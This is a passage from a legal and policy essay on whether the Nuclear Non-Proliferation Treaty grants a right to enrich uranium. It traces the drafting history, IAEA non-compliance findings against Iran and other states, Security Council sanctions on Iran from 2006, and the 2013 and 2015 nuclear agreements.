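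Ford makes a strong case that non-proliferation was the treaty's main purpose. He told Joyner that the committee's mandate from the General Assembly did not mention peaceful use, and he believes American diplomats invented the phrase "three pillars" in the 1980s to draw attention away from disarmament. Zarate adds that the broad reading leads to an absurd result, because a treaty against nuclear weapons would help its members come close to having them.

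However, a treaty's purpose is more useful for interpreting an unclear word than for inferring a ban that the drafters did not write. The NPT was also meant to bring in countries such as West Germany and Japan, which had both asked for assurances about their civilian nuclear industries.

The narrow reading is weakest on the drafting history. Its supporters point out that the committee rejected several amendments. Besides Mexico's proposed "duty to contribute" and the proposals by Brazil on peaceful explosives and Italy on guaranteed supply, Zarate lists a Romanian proposal to call the right "absolute". Ford mentions a Mexican proposal for a right to use nuclear energy "in any manner". Sokolski's 2026 commentary describes the amendments as attempts to guarantee access to the entire fuel cycle.

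Most of these governments were asking for help or for explosives. Even Spain's memorandum concerned only access to information. Negotiators can reject a guarantee of supply without forbidding a state to build its own plant.

Sokolski also says the Swedish, British and Burmese delegates explained that the amendments failed because fuel-making is too close to bomb-making for any inspection to be timely. Zarate quotes their speeches. Sir Michael Wright of Britain urged the committee to concentrate on fissile material. Alva Myrdal of Sweden compared the path to a weapon to a ladder with many rungs, and warned that a ban on the last rung would come late. Maung Maung Gyi of Burma said that a promise not to make weapons would "in effect mean forgoing the production of fissionable material".

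Wright spoke in September 1962, Myrdal in February 1966 and Maung Maung Gyi in March 1966, all before August 1967, when a draft first included a peaceful-use article. They therefore can't have been explaining why the committee rejected amendments to that article. Their speeches show that some delegates wanted a wider ban. The final treaty did not adopt one, and instead put the production of fissile material under inspection.

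American officials' assurances during the negotiations support the conditional reading more directly. Goodman, citing Shaker's history, reports that the assurances covered both making and stockpiling enriched uranium, provided that the enrichment process and the enriched uranium were under IAEA safeguards. The Johnson administration told the Senate the same thing in the 1968 ratification hearings. Goodman considers these statements authoritative because they came from one of the two co-chairmen.

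The assurances given during the negotiations count for more under Article 32 than the Senate testimony, because other governments could rely on them when deciding whether to join. The testimony came from one government, after the text was final, and was addressed to an American audience. Still, it was a public commitment on a point where the United States had strong reason to want a stricter rule.

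In Goodman's view, whether a particular activity is lawful depends on the prohibitions and requirements in Articles I, II and III, not on Article IV. An inspected enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel is lawful because it breaks none of them, while a secret plant violates Article III, which requires inspection. Whether a state caught with a secret plant forfeits any right to run an open one later is a separate dispute.

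### Review conferences and American practice

In the final documents of their 1985, 2000 and 2010 review conferences, the parties agreed to respect each country's choices in peaceful nuclear energy without jeopardising its fuel-cycle policies. Supporters of the broad reading can fairly cite this as evidence that the parties regard enrichment as a national decision.

The same conferences also provide evidence that the right is conditional. As Zarate notes in his chapter of Sokolski's 2010 volume, the parties agreed in 2000 that states must exercise the right in conformity with "articles I, II and III". This adds Article III, on safeguards, which paragraph 1 leaves out. The NAM used the same words at its 2006 summit. Iran's allies in the movement had therefore accepted, at least politically, that states exercising the right must also accept inspection.

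Ford doubts that any of this counts as a legal agreement. He made this argument about disarmament, in reply to Joyner's claim that steps adopted in 2000 had become part of the treaty's meaning. He found no evidence that the drafters of any review conference document believed they were settling an interpretation, and joked that telling delegates their text would be binding was a good way to prevent agreement. If he is right, his own side can't rely on the reference to Article III as binding, and neither can the other side rely on the language about respecting fuel-cycle choices. It seems reasonable to treat both passages as evidence of what the parties thought, but not as law.

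The United States, the government with the strongest interest in the narrow reading, has never adopted it consistently:

- In *NPT Article IV* (2005), a speech to that year's review conference, Ford said that the treaty was "silent" on whether states that comply with it may develop the full fuel cycle, and that it gives no right to receive any particular technology. Sokolski later told Congress that Ford had tried to get a stronger text approved, and thought it might have denied a right to develop enrichment even at home.
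- In 2007 the Energy Department wrote that all parties "retain the right to pursue enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes". Leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee called this a mistake and asked the State Department for its view. Ford recounts that the reply took four months and did not answer the question.
- NPEC's *Actually, the NPT Doesn’t Guarantee a Right to Make Nuclear Fuel* concedes, as "the awkward bit", that senior officials under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama publicly accepted that Iran had the right.
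- Sokolski reports that Christopher Yeaw, the American delegate, called Iran's right to enrich "imaginary" at the review conference on 29 April 2026. The word does not appear in Yeaw's *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference* (2026), delivered that day. The statement criticises Iran for breaking its safeguards agreement and for holding uranium enriched beyond any credible civilian need, and leaves the scope of Article IV alone.

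The parties' practice gives little support to the narrow reading, since its main potential sponsor is so divided and several non-nuclear-weapon states have openly made nuclear fuel.

The drafters may have meant to leave the question open. Zarate cites Fred Iklé, an American scholar of negotiation, who wrote in 1964 that parties sometimes use "equivocal" language to cover up a disagreement so that they can conclude a larger deal. Each knows that the other understands the words differently. This describes the promise of supply in paragraph 2 very well. It fits enrichment less well, because American officials had told their allies what they thought the treaty allowed, and that was what the allies wanted to hear.

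The conditional reading therefore has the best support in the treaty's wording and drafting history. But it depends heavily on the words "peaceful purposes", which the treaty does not define. Iran cites ship propulsion as a peaceful reason to enrich above 20%, whereas the law article *What's Intent Got to Do With It* argues that American policy should not accept naval reactor fuel as a peaceful purpose. If ship propulsion does count as peaceful, a party that complies with its safeguards agreement may enrich uranium to 60%, which completes 98% of the separative work for a bomb.

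## Whether breaking safeguards forfeits the right

Article IV makes the peaceful-use right conditional on Articles I and II but not on Article III, the safeguards article. A state can break Article III without breaking Article II, for example by running centrifuges on undeclared uranium before its leaders have decided to build a bomb. On a literal reading, that state keeps its peaceful-use right even though it has violated the treaty.

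Governments and lawyers who reject this result have proposed several legal routes from the breach to the loss of the right.

### Article III as an unwritten condition

The simplest argument for forfeiture is that compliance with Article III is an unstated condition of the right. Ford argued this in his 2005 speech to the review conference, saying that nuclear activities must conform with Articles I and II "(as well as with Article III)". He said that states that broke any of the three "should not receive Article IV benefits", and that Article IV would not shield their nuclear programmes from measures that other states took "jointly or separately".

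The review conferences have moved partway towards this view. In 2000 the parties named Article III alongside Articles I and II. The 2010 text, reproduced in *Materials from Previous Review Conferences* (2026), lists "articles I, II, III and IV". But the conference only took note of that passage, which a footnote describes as the president's own account of the proceedings. The parties did adopt an action plan. Under Action 57, states that develop nuclear energy must accompany it with "commitments to and ongoing implementation of safeguards". Action 27 stresses the importance of resolving every case of non-compliance in line with the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty. Neither action takes the right away from a state that breaks its safeguards agreement.

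If compliance with Article III is a condition of the right, a state in breach should lose the right only until it complies again. It is unclear who would decide when a state has breached the article or returned to compliance. *Iran and The Limits of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Spies, 2007) points out that the NPT has no executive body and lists no penalties. In practice each government would judge for itself or follow the IAEA's Board of Governors.

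Even if the state lost the protection of paragraph 1, nothing in the rest of the treaty would ban it from enriching under inspection. Article III would require the state to declare its secret plant and let inspectors in, but not to close it.

### Secrecy as evidence of a weapons programme

The right is expressly conditional on conformity with Article II, so a safeguards breach matters more if it shows that the state is trying to make a weapon. Ford's speech listed warning signs, including undeclared facilities, front companies, systematic deception of inspectors, and a programme that makes far more sense for weapons than for civilian use. Another American diplomat, Jackie Sanders, warned the same conference that a party might build all the non-nuclear parts of a bomb while meeting its safeguards obligations. IAEA inspectors check nuclear material and have no authority to investigate activities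 that have no link to it.

Spies replies that a state can do many of these things without wanting a bomb. It may want the prestige of an advanced technology or fuel for naval reactors, and governments everywhere pay for projects that make no economic sense. He also notes that the drafters rejected a Soviet proposal to ban "preparation" for the manufacture of weapons, which would have put a state in violation at an earlier stage. He thinks a state forfeits the right only after it violates Article II or commits safeguards violations that include diverting material to weapons.

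Spies is right about each sign taken alone. Prestige might explain why a state builds an uneconomic enrichment plant, but not why it hides one. Several signs together can reasonably persuade a government that a programme is military, but its conclusion does not bind other governments, because no institution has the power to rule on Article II. The United States concluded that Iran's undeclared programme was meant to produce weapons and therefore broke Article II, but Iran has always denied seeking weapons. The treaty also has no procedure for restoring the right of a state that has abandoned a weapons programme. Presumably the state needs to dismantle the programme and convince other governments that it has done so.

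### Suspension and countermeasures

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties deals with broken treaties in Article 60. A material breach is one that repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its object or purpose. Serious safeguards violations probably qualify, since inspection is how the parties learn whether the others are keeping Article II. When one party to a multilateral treaty commits a material breach, the other parties have three options:

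- By unanimous agreement, they may suspend or terminate the treaty, in whole or in part.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty in its own relations with the offender.
- Any other party may suspend the treaty with respect to itself, if the treaty is of a kind where one state's breach radically changes everyone's position.

About 190 states could hardly reach unanimity when Russia and China support the accused. A single state could suspend its duty under paragraph 2 to facilitate exchanges with the offender, but that would not forbid the offender anything. If Goodman is right that the treaty recognises a right states already had, suspending the treaty would not remove that right. Suspending the whole treaty would be worse, because it would also release the offender from its promise to the suspending state not to acquire nuclear weapons. Suspension is meant to be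 temporary, and while it lasts the parties must not obstruct the treaty's resumption.

Countermeasures work similarly. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state injured by a breach may withhold something it owes the offender to bring the offender back into compliance. The response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. It cannot include force, and it must stop when the offender complies. Each injured state judges for itself whether a breach justifies a response, but if it misjudges the facts, its response is unlawful.

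If Kelsen's view of obstruction is right, a countermeasure might temporarily excuse other states for blocking a shipment of centrifuge parts. On Hohfeld's view, they may not need an excuse. On either view, the offender may still build the centrifuges itself.

### The IAEA's remedies

Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute is the only route with a standing body to make the decision. When inspectors report non-compliance, the Board calls on the state to remedy it and reports it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not remedy it within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off IAEA assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. If the Board recommends it, the IAEA's General Conference, made up of all members, may also suspend the state's membership privileges by a two-thirds vote.

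All of these measures can be reversed. *UK government's NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran (2026)*, a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, told the Board that it could one day decide that Iran "has returned to full compliance". But the measures affect only what the IAEA and its members supply. As Spies observes, they would not stop a determined state from building a plant with its own equipment.

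Article III requires inspectors to apply safeguards in a way that complies with Article IV. Spies believes this limits enforcement as well as inspection. Goodman thinks it protects peaceful programmes from intrusive inspection but leaves states free to penalise a government that breaks its agreement. Goodman's reading is more convincing, because the requirement covers how safeguards are applied, not what happens when a state violates them.

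The Security Council can order a state to stop enriching uranium, as it did with Iran from 2006. Its authority comes from the UN Charter, so it does not need to show that the state has forfeited any right under the NPT.

### Iran, Libya, South Korea and Egypt

Between 2003 and 2005 the Board considered four non-nuclear-weapon states that had failed to declare nuclear work.

| State | Undeclared activity | Board's decision | Effect on the programme |
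|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Eighteen years of unreported nuclear material and facilities, including work on enrichment | Non-compliance finding, September 2005 | Iran began enriching at Natanz in February 2006 |
| Libya | Imports of uranium and centrifuges for a weapons programme, and documents on bomb design | Non-compliance finding, March 2004, with praise for its cooperation | Libya gave up the enrichment equipment and kept its research reactor |
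| South Korea | Laser enrichment of about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77%, and separation of less than a gram of plutonium in 1982 | "Serious concern", November 2004, but no finding | Its power reactors kept running |
| Egypt | Small experiments with uranium and thorium, some in research reactors | Discussion in early 2005, but no finding | No restriction, and Egypt later began building a power station |

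Libya announced in December 2003 that it would abandon its weapons programme, and American and British teams helped remove the equipment. The Board reported Libya to the Security Council for information only, and the Council welcomed Libya's decision. The Board did not declare that Libya had lost its right, although Libya was the strongest case among the four for losing it through a violation of Article II. Libya went on operating a reactor under inspection.

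Iran's case took longer. Inspectors had documented its failures by November 2003, but according to Perkovich's *Defining Iran's Nuclear Rights* (2006), Iran pleaded for an alternative to being reported to the Security Council. France, Germany and the United Kingdom negotiated one, under which Iran voluntarily suspended enrichment while talks continued. In August 2005 Iran restarted a plant at Isfahan that converts uranium into the form used in centrifuges. The Board made its finding on 24 September, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions. Venezuela voted against, and most of the non-aligned members abstained.

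Spies argues that this finding had a weak legal basis. It relied on a report almost two years old, although the IAEA's director general had since reported that all of Iran's declared material was accounted for. Spies also thinks that Article XII.C covers only projects that the IAEA itself assists. Under Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, the Board may report a state when it finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board did not make that finding in 2005, but referred to an absence of confidence that the programme was exclusively peaceful.

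The point about Article 19 is good. The point about assisted projects is weaker, because Article XII also applies to any "other arrangement" under which states ask the IAEA to apply safeguards. The director general's assurance covered only declared material, so it could not settle a case about concealment. Spies adds that the Board's earlier findings came when states were actively obstructing inspectors, but Libya was not doing so.

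### The finding of June 2025

The Board found Iran in non-compliance again on 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against (AFP, *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'*, 2025).

This time the Board cited every available provision. In the IAEA resolution *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), it found Iran in non-compliance under Article XII.C, stated that the IAEA could not rule out diversion, the finding that Article 19 requires, and raised the matter as a question of international security. The evidence concerned undeclared nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The IAEA had concluded that the three sites were part of a "structured programme" that Iran ran until the early 2000s. Iran had kept material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad until 2018, and inspectors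 did not know where it went.

Iran's foreign ministry denies any non-compliance. In Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), its spokesman blames the alleged failures on the Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites. This is a serious answer to complaints about access since the attacks, because inspectors may be unable to enter a bombed plant safely. But it does not address the Board's finding of 12 June 2025, which came the day before the attacks began and concerned failures since 2019.

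As remedies, the Board told Iran to explain the uranium particles, reveal where the missing material or equipment was, and provide documents and access. It noted concern about Iran's growing stock of highly enriched uranium but did not tell Iran to stop enriching, which bears directly on the peaceful-use right. In June 2026 the Board passed another resolution, IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which mentioned a duty to suspend enrichment but attributed it to the Security Council.

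The Board did not report the 2025 finding to the Security Council until September 2026. The four Western governments called the report a "mandatory obligation" under the Statute, but acknowledged that the Board had repeatedly delayed it to give Iran time. Article 19 of the safeguards agreement provides only that the Board "may" report. Whichever text governs, the Board has treated the timing as its own choice. Russia, China and Iran jointly objected that the decision "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). This objection is hard to sustain, since both texts provide for such a report.

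### Whether only cooperation can be suspended

Spies argues that Iran broke Article III but kept its rights under Article IV. Perkovich, an analyst at Carnegie, holds that Iran had lost "at least temporarily" the full enjoyment of its rights, because it had not allowed the IAEA to verify that it was meeting the conditions attached to them. He calls this an enforcement problem, not a rights problem, and expected later negotiations to cover the terms on which Iran could enrich uranium again.

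The cases support Spies's legal view that breaking safeguards does not forfeit the right. Nobody invoked Article 60 to cancel a state's peaceful-use right, and the Board never declared that a state had lost it. Even in its strongest finding, the Board asked Iran for information and access. Other governments could stop selling to an offender, but only the Security Council ordered one to stop enriching uranium.

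Perkovich better describes the practical effect of a breach, which is that the state loses the presumption that its work is peaceful, and with it most of its suppliers and much of its diplomatic protection. The reply that "only cooperation can be suspended" applies to a plant that the state has since declared and opened to inspectors, but not to a hidden one, because the state never had a right to enrich in secret. The declared and inspected plant may be lawful under the NPT even while the state is in breach elsewhere, unless the breach shows that the plant itself serves a weapons programme.

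### Whether the Board applied the same rule to everyone

The IAEA's defenders can point to the scale of the activity to explain which states the Board found in non-compliance. South Korea enriched about one part in 125,000 of the uranium a bomb needs, and the Board noted that the experiments had stopped. Egypt's work was also laboratory-scale. Iran and Libya, however, had both secretly bought centrifuge technology through the network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. Cooperation can explain why Libya received praise afterwards and Iran received sanctions.

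But neither the Statute nor the safeguards agreements exempt small quantities. South Korea had enriched uranium close to weapon grade and failed to report it, which is a breach in the ordinary sense. The Board could have found South Korea in non-compliance and welcomed its corrective steps, as it had done with Libya, but it made no such finding. Ten months later South Korea, then a member of the Board, voted to find Iran in non-compliance. India also voted in favour and Pakistan abstained, although neither has joined the NPT.

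The timing of the Iranian finding also weakens the claim that the rule is neutral. The Board had known of the violations since 2003 but made its finding only after Iran restarted the Isfahan plant, which was under safeguards. Perkovich replies that Iran had asked for the delay and had agreed to the suspension in exchange. That answers the charge of bad faith, but it also confirms that the Board was using a past breach as leverage over activity that the treaty permits. Iran's violations were far more serious than South Korea's or Egypt's, so Iran can't fairly claim that the Board should have treated all three alike. Its complaint about procedure is stronger, because the Board had no published standard for how serious a failure must be to count as non-compliance.

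## The Security Council orders Iran to stop enriching, 2006 to 2015

Iran first stopped enriching uranium by agreement. In October 2003, while IAEA inspectors were uncovering its secret work, it told France, Germany and the United Kingdom that it would temporarily suspend enrichment. A second agreement, reached in Paris in November 2004, extended the suspension to uranium conversion. The IAEA's Board of Governors called the suspension "a voluntary, non-legally binding, confidence-building measure".

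Iran wanted the pause to end in limited enrichment under inspection. In July 2005 it proposed that the IAEA decide the number of centrifuges and the monitoring for "an initial limited operation at Natanz", Iran's main enrichment site. In their August offer, the Europeans instead asked Iran to "make a binding commitment not to pursue fuel cycle activities", apart from building and running light-water power reactors and research reactors. Iran refused and restarted its conversion plant at Isfahan. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in September and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006.

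Javad Zarif, then Iran's ambassador to the UN, called this refusal "the sole reason" for the pressure on Iran at the UN Security Council's *5500th meeting* (2006). That claim leaves out Iran's record of concealment. But he had some evidence that the European governments wanted to make the voluntary suspension compulsory. At the UN Security Council's *5612th meeting* (2006), he read out a letter of 16 March 2006 from a senior British diplomat to his French, German and American counterparts. The letter suggested having the Security Council make the suspension mandatory so that Iran could no longer argue it was voluntary.

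### The six resolutions

The Council began with a statement by its president on 29 March 2006, which asked Iran to suspend enrichment but did not oblige it to, and then adopted six resolutions.

| Resolution | Date | Vote | Charter article | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1696 | 31 July 2006 | 14 to 1 (Qatar against) | 40 | Suspension of enrichment and reprocessing, including research, by 31 August |
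| 1737 | 23 December 2006 | Unanimous | 41 | A halt to heavy-water projects, an embargo on nuclear and missile technology, and asset freezes |
| 1747 | 24 March 2007 | Unanimous | 41 | A ban on Iranian arms exports, and more asset freezes |
| 1803 | 3 March 2008 | 14 to 0 (Indonesia abstaining) | 41 | Travel bans, a wider ban on dual-use goods, and a call for cargo inspections |
| 1835 | 27 September 2008 | Unanimous | None | Nothing new |
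| 1929 | 9 June 2010 | 12 to 2 (Brazil and Turkey against, Lebanon abstaining) | 41 | A ban on selling Iran heavy weapons, and on Iranian investment in enrichment abroad |

Suspension became binding with resolution 1696, which the Council adopted under Article 40 of the UN Charter. That article lets the Council call for provisional measures to stop a situation from getting worse. Britain, France and Russia each told the Council that the resolution made the IAEA's request mandatory, and China reminded Iran that Article 25 of the Charter obliges members to carry out Council decisions. A lawyer could still object that "call upon", the verb in Article 40, expresses a request. Resolution 1737 removed that doubt five months later. In it the Council "decides" that Iran "shall" suspend, acting under Article 41, which covers compulsory measures short of force.

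Qatar voted against resolution 1696 mainly because of its timing, not because of Article IV. Its ambassador considered the demand on Iran legitimate, but he objected to making it during the war in Lebanon, while Iran was still studying a new offer. China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had made that offer in June 2006. It included light-water reactors, a share in an enrichment plant in Russia and legally binding assurances of fuel. If Iran gave up its freedom to develop enrichment, at least for a time, it would receive a firmer entitlement to supply than Article IV contains.

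Under resolution 1737, the Council would suspend the sanctions for as long as Iran suspended enrichment, and would end them once Iran had met every demand of the Council and the IAEA's Board. Iran did neither, and three months later the Council adopted resolution 1747. *The Security Council and Iran* (Spies, 2007) observes that this resolution carried out the Council's earlier threat of further sanctions.

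The drafters worded the peaceful-use right with some care. The text printed in the United Nations' *Security Council Toughens Sanctions Against Iran, Adds Arms Embargo* (2007) recalls the right of NPT parties to "research, production and use of nuclear energy" in nearly the same words as Article IV, but leaves out "inalienable". The same passage appears in resolution 1803.

Resolution 1803 also recorded a promise by the six governments to treat Iran's programme like that of any other non-nuclear-weapon state once the world was confident that it was exclusively peaceful. The United Nations' *Security Council Tightens Restrictions on Iran’s Proliferation-Sensitive Nuclear Activities* (2008) includes the resolution's text and Indonesia's reasons for abstaining. By then Iran had agreed a plan with the IAEA to answer questions about its past work, and Indonesia saw no use in further sanctions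 while Iran was cooperating. Iran claimed that its answers had removed the grounds for the case. The Council welcomed the progress but kept the order to suspend enrichment, so answering questions about old breaches was not enough for Iran to resume it lawfully.

The Council adopted resolution 1835 in a five-minute meeting. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Earlier Resolutions on Iran’s Uranium Enrichment* (2008), Indonesia voted for it because it contained no new sanctions.

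The Council's unanimity ended in 2010. On 17 May, Brazil and Turkey signed the Tehran Declaration with Iran, under which Iran would send 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium to Turkey in exchange for fuel for a research reactor. The declaration stated that the right to peaceful use included "enrichment activities", which the Council's resolutions had never done. Brazil and Turkey wanted time for the exchange to work. In the debate summarised in the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Additional Sanctions on Iran* (2010), other members praised their effort but objected that it left Iran enriching in defiance of the Council. Iran had begun enriching to 20% in February, and the 1,200 kilograms were only about half of its stock. Turkey's ambassador nevertheless expected Iran to discuss "the suspension of enrichment" with the six governments.

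### The Charter against the treaty

The Council's legal case rests on two articles of the UN Charter. Article 25 commits UN members to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 gives their Charter obligations priority over those under any other international agreement. The Carnegie Endowment's *UN Resolution 1696 Moots Iranian Legal Claims* (2006) therefore argued that the first resolution undermined the legal basis for Iran's refusal to suspend enrichment.

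The Security Council needed only Article 25 of the UN Charter to make its order binding on Iran. The first paragraph of Article IV does not oblige anyone to enrich uranium, so Iran could stop without breaking the NPT. Suppliers needed Article 103 of the Charter, which settles conflicts between obligations, to show that the embargo in resolution 1737 came first. The second paragraph of Article IV commits them to facilitate exchanges of equipment and materials, some of which the resolution forbade.

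Article 25 covers only decisions taken "in accordance with the present Charter", and Iran argued that the Council's decisions against it were not. Before the Council can impose sanctions, Article 39 requires it to determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. American diplomats called Iran's programme a threat in their speeches, but in the resolutions the Council only expressed concern about "proliferation risks". In October 2006, the Council did determine that North Korea's nuclear test was a threat to international peace and security. It probably left this out for Iran deliberately, since Russia and China wanted to avoid giving any basis for military action.

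Zarif also disputed the facts. The IAEA had seen no material diverted to weapons. It could not yet rule out undeclared material, but he pointed out that the same was true of 45 other countries, including 14 in Europe. In December 2007 American intelligence agencies strengthened his case by publishing their judgement that Iran had halted its weapons programme in the autumn of 2003.

The Council's defenders can answer that it implicitly determines that there is a threat when it acts under Article 41, and that the Charter does not require a weapon to exist before there is a threat. Iran, unlike the 45 other countries, had hidden an enrichment programme. The American estimate also implied that Iran had once had a weapons programme. France added that enrichment had no "credible civilian application in Iran today", and Iran had no working power reactor until 2011, when one opened at Bushehr with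 Russian fuel. These points make it reasonable to see a threat, although the Council could have avoided much of the argument by saying so in its text.

To win on this ground, Iran would have to show both that the finding was missing or wrong and that someone other than the Council may overrule it. The second is harder. In 1995 the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in the *Tadić* case, that the Council is subject to law but has very wide discretion in deciding what counts as a threat.

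Iran also objected to the procedure. Its ambassador, Mohammad Khazaee, argued in the United Nations' *Statements by National Governments* (2008) that the case had reached the Council in violation of the IAEA Statute. Even if he was right, the Council can take up a threat to the peace without a report from the IAEA.

The claim that nobody can remove an "inalienable" right is the hardest to support. The right would have to be a peremptory norm, a rule such as the ban on genocide that states cannot set aside by agreement and that, in the view of many lawyers, also binds the Council. Governments have not treated enrichment as such a norm. Article IV does not support the claim either, because it protects the right only from the NPT's own terms.

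Several members also denied that they were taking away Iran's right. Japan told the Council that Iran had the right "just as much as any other country", and Tanzania supported resolution 1737 on the understanding that it did not constrain that right. Article 40 of the UN Charter describes provisional measures as "without prejudice to the rights, claims, or position of the parties". Russia relied on that article to call the suspension an interim measure rather than a goal in itself. On this view, the Council had only barred Iran from exercising the right for a while.

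Zarif replied that the sponsors meant to "prolong and perpetuate" the suspension. This is Iran's best argument, because the order had no end date. It was to last until other governments had confidence in Iran, and lifting it permanently required a new Council decision, which any of the five permanent members could veto. The temporary measure could therefore last indefinitely. But these terms show that the order was harsh more clearly than they show that it was unlawful.

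### Why no court decided

The nearest precedent concerns Libya. In 1992 the Council ordered it to hand over two men accused of bombing an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya claimed a right under a 1971 aviation treaty to try them itself, and asked the International Court of Justice to protect that right while it heard the case. The judges refused by 11 votes to 5, holding that the duty to obey the Council appeared, at that early stage, to prevail over the treaty. In 1998 the court agreed to hear the full case, but the parties withdrew it in 2003, before the judges ruled on whether the Council had acted lawfully.

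The ruling suggests that Iran would have struggled to win a case, and it had no obvious court to bring one in. Only states can be parties before the International Court of Justice, so Iran could not sue the Council there, and it could sue individual members only if they had accepted the court's jurisdiction over the dispute. The NPT has no compulsory arbitration clause, since the co-chairmen had ignored Switzerland's request for one. Iran's safeguards agreement provides for arbitration with the IAEA but excludes disputes over the Board's findings on diversion.

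The General Assembly could have asked for an advisory opinion, which would have carried great weight without being binding, but it never did. European courts struck down some asset freezes on Iranian banks, ruling that governments had not produced enough evidence against the banks. Those judgments did not affect the order to stop enriching.

### Enrichment under the orders

When the Council adopted resolution 1696, Iran was running one cascade of 164 centrifuges in a pilot plant at Natanz and had almost no enriched uranium. It had about 3,000 centrifuges there by November 2007. In September 2009 it acknowledged a second enrichment plant, built inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. By November 2013 IAEA inspectors counted about 19,000 installed centrifuges, roughly half of them enriching.

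Iran then held about 7.2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges, enriched to no more than 5%. That much gas at 3.5% is enough for about six bombs if enriched further. Iran also had nearly 200 kilograms of the gas enriched to close to 20%.

The orders therefore failed to stop enrichment, but they may have slowed the programme. The embargo made it harder to buy special steel and carbon fibre for better centrifuges, and most of Iran's machines were still the IR-1, an old and inefficient design. Sabotage, which the Council had not authorised, also slowed the programme. Around 2009 and 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, probably wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz.

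American and European sanctions, imposed outside the Council, did more economic damage than the Council's own, cutting Iran's oil exports by about half between 2011 and 2013. Both sides then had reasons to compromise. In June 2013, Iranians elected President Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to end the confrontation. In secret talks in Oman, American officials told Iran that they could consider accepting limited enrichment.

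### The interim deal of 2013

Iran and the six governments reached an interim agreement, the Joint Plan of Action, in Geneva on 24 November 2013. In return for limited sanctions relief, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5%, agreed to dilute or convert its uranium enriched to 20%, and installed no more centrifuges. The final settlement was to let Iran "fully enjoy its right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes" and include "a mutually defined enrichment program". The negotiators put the two phrases close together but did not make enrichment part of the right.

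Within hours, the two sides gave opposite accounts of the text. John Kerry, the American secretary of state, said that it did not recognise a right to enrich and that the NPT contains no such right. Rouhani told Iranians that the world had accepted their right to enrichment.

The deal also contradicted the Council's own orders. The Council's five permanent members had agreed to a plan under which Iran would continue enriching, even though it was still legally bound to suspend all enrichment.

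### The 2015 nuclear deal and resolution 2231

The final agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, followed in Vienna on 14 July 2015. It allowed enrichment within limits that would expire on different dates.

| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, or the equivalent | 15 years |
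| Centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz | 5,060 IR-1 machines | 10 years |
| Fordow | 1,044 IR-1 machines, with no uranium enrichment | 15 years |

American negotiators chose these limits so that Iran would need at least a year to make enough material for one bomb, and that estimate is roughly right. An IR-1 does somewhat less than one separative work unit a year, so 5,060 of them do perhaps 4,000 to 4,500, while enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes about 4,800. The permitted stock gave Iran only a small head start, since 300 kilograms of the gas contain about 203 kilograms of uranium, less than a third of what a bomb needs at that enrichment level.

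The permitted centrifuges could do less than a twentieth of the enrichment work needed to fuel one large power reactor. Iran kept the technology and the principle of enriching on its own soil, but for ten years it could not have made the fuel for a power station. The limits left it with something close to the "initial limited operation at Natanz" that it had proposed in July 2005, when it had far fewer centrifuges to give up.

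The Council endorsed the deal unanimously on 20 July 2015 in resolution 2231, which would end all six earlier resolutions once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken its first steps under the deal. The IAEA did so on 16 January 2016, and Iran's duty to suspend enrichment lapsed. Resolution 2231 also included snapback, a procedure for restoring the old resolutions that no permanent member could veto.

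The legal form of the limits had also changed. In 2006 the Council decided that Iran "shall" suspend. In 2015 it endorsed the agreement and urged its "full implementation", and the agreement describes both sides' commitments as "voluntary measures". This weakens any claim that the Charter directly obliged Iran to stay below 3.67%, although snapback gave Iran a strong reason to do so. Iran had returned to the kind of undertaking it gave in 2003, but this one was far more detailed and carried a penalty.

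The parties also agreed that the deal's provisions "should not be considered as setting precedents" for other states or for rights under the NPT, and the Council repeated this in the resolution. The disclaimer suited the United States, which did not want other countries to demand enrichment plants because Iran had them. It also suited Iran, which did not want temporary limits to become the standard for the Non-Aligned Movement. Because of the disclaimer, lawyers can't cite the deal as an agreed interpretation of Article IV, though a government can still ask for the same terms.

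American officials presented the deal as a set of verified restrictions on a programme whose existence they could not ignore, and maintained that they had conceded no right to enrich. Rouhani's government presented it as the world's acceptance of Iranian enrichment and the end of resolutions it had always considered unlawful. In a statement sent to the Council on the day of the vote, Iran added that nothing in the deal implied it accepted the sanctions as valid.

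Each government could find support in the agreement. The United States could point out that it again mentions only a right to "nuclear energy", while Iran could point to its pages of rules for operating Iranian centrifuges. The agreement also repeated the promise that Iran's programme would eventually be treated like any other non-nuclear-weapon state's. Iran took this to mean that it could enrich on an industrial scale after the limits expired. A government that reads Article IV narrowly could accept the same promise, because it does not think any non-nuclear-weapon state has a right to enrich.

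## Iran and the demand for zero enrichment, 2018 to 2026

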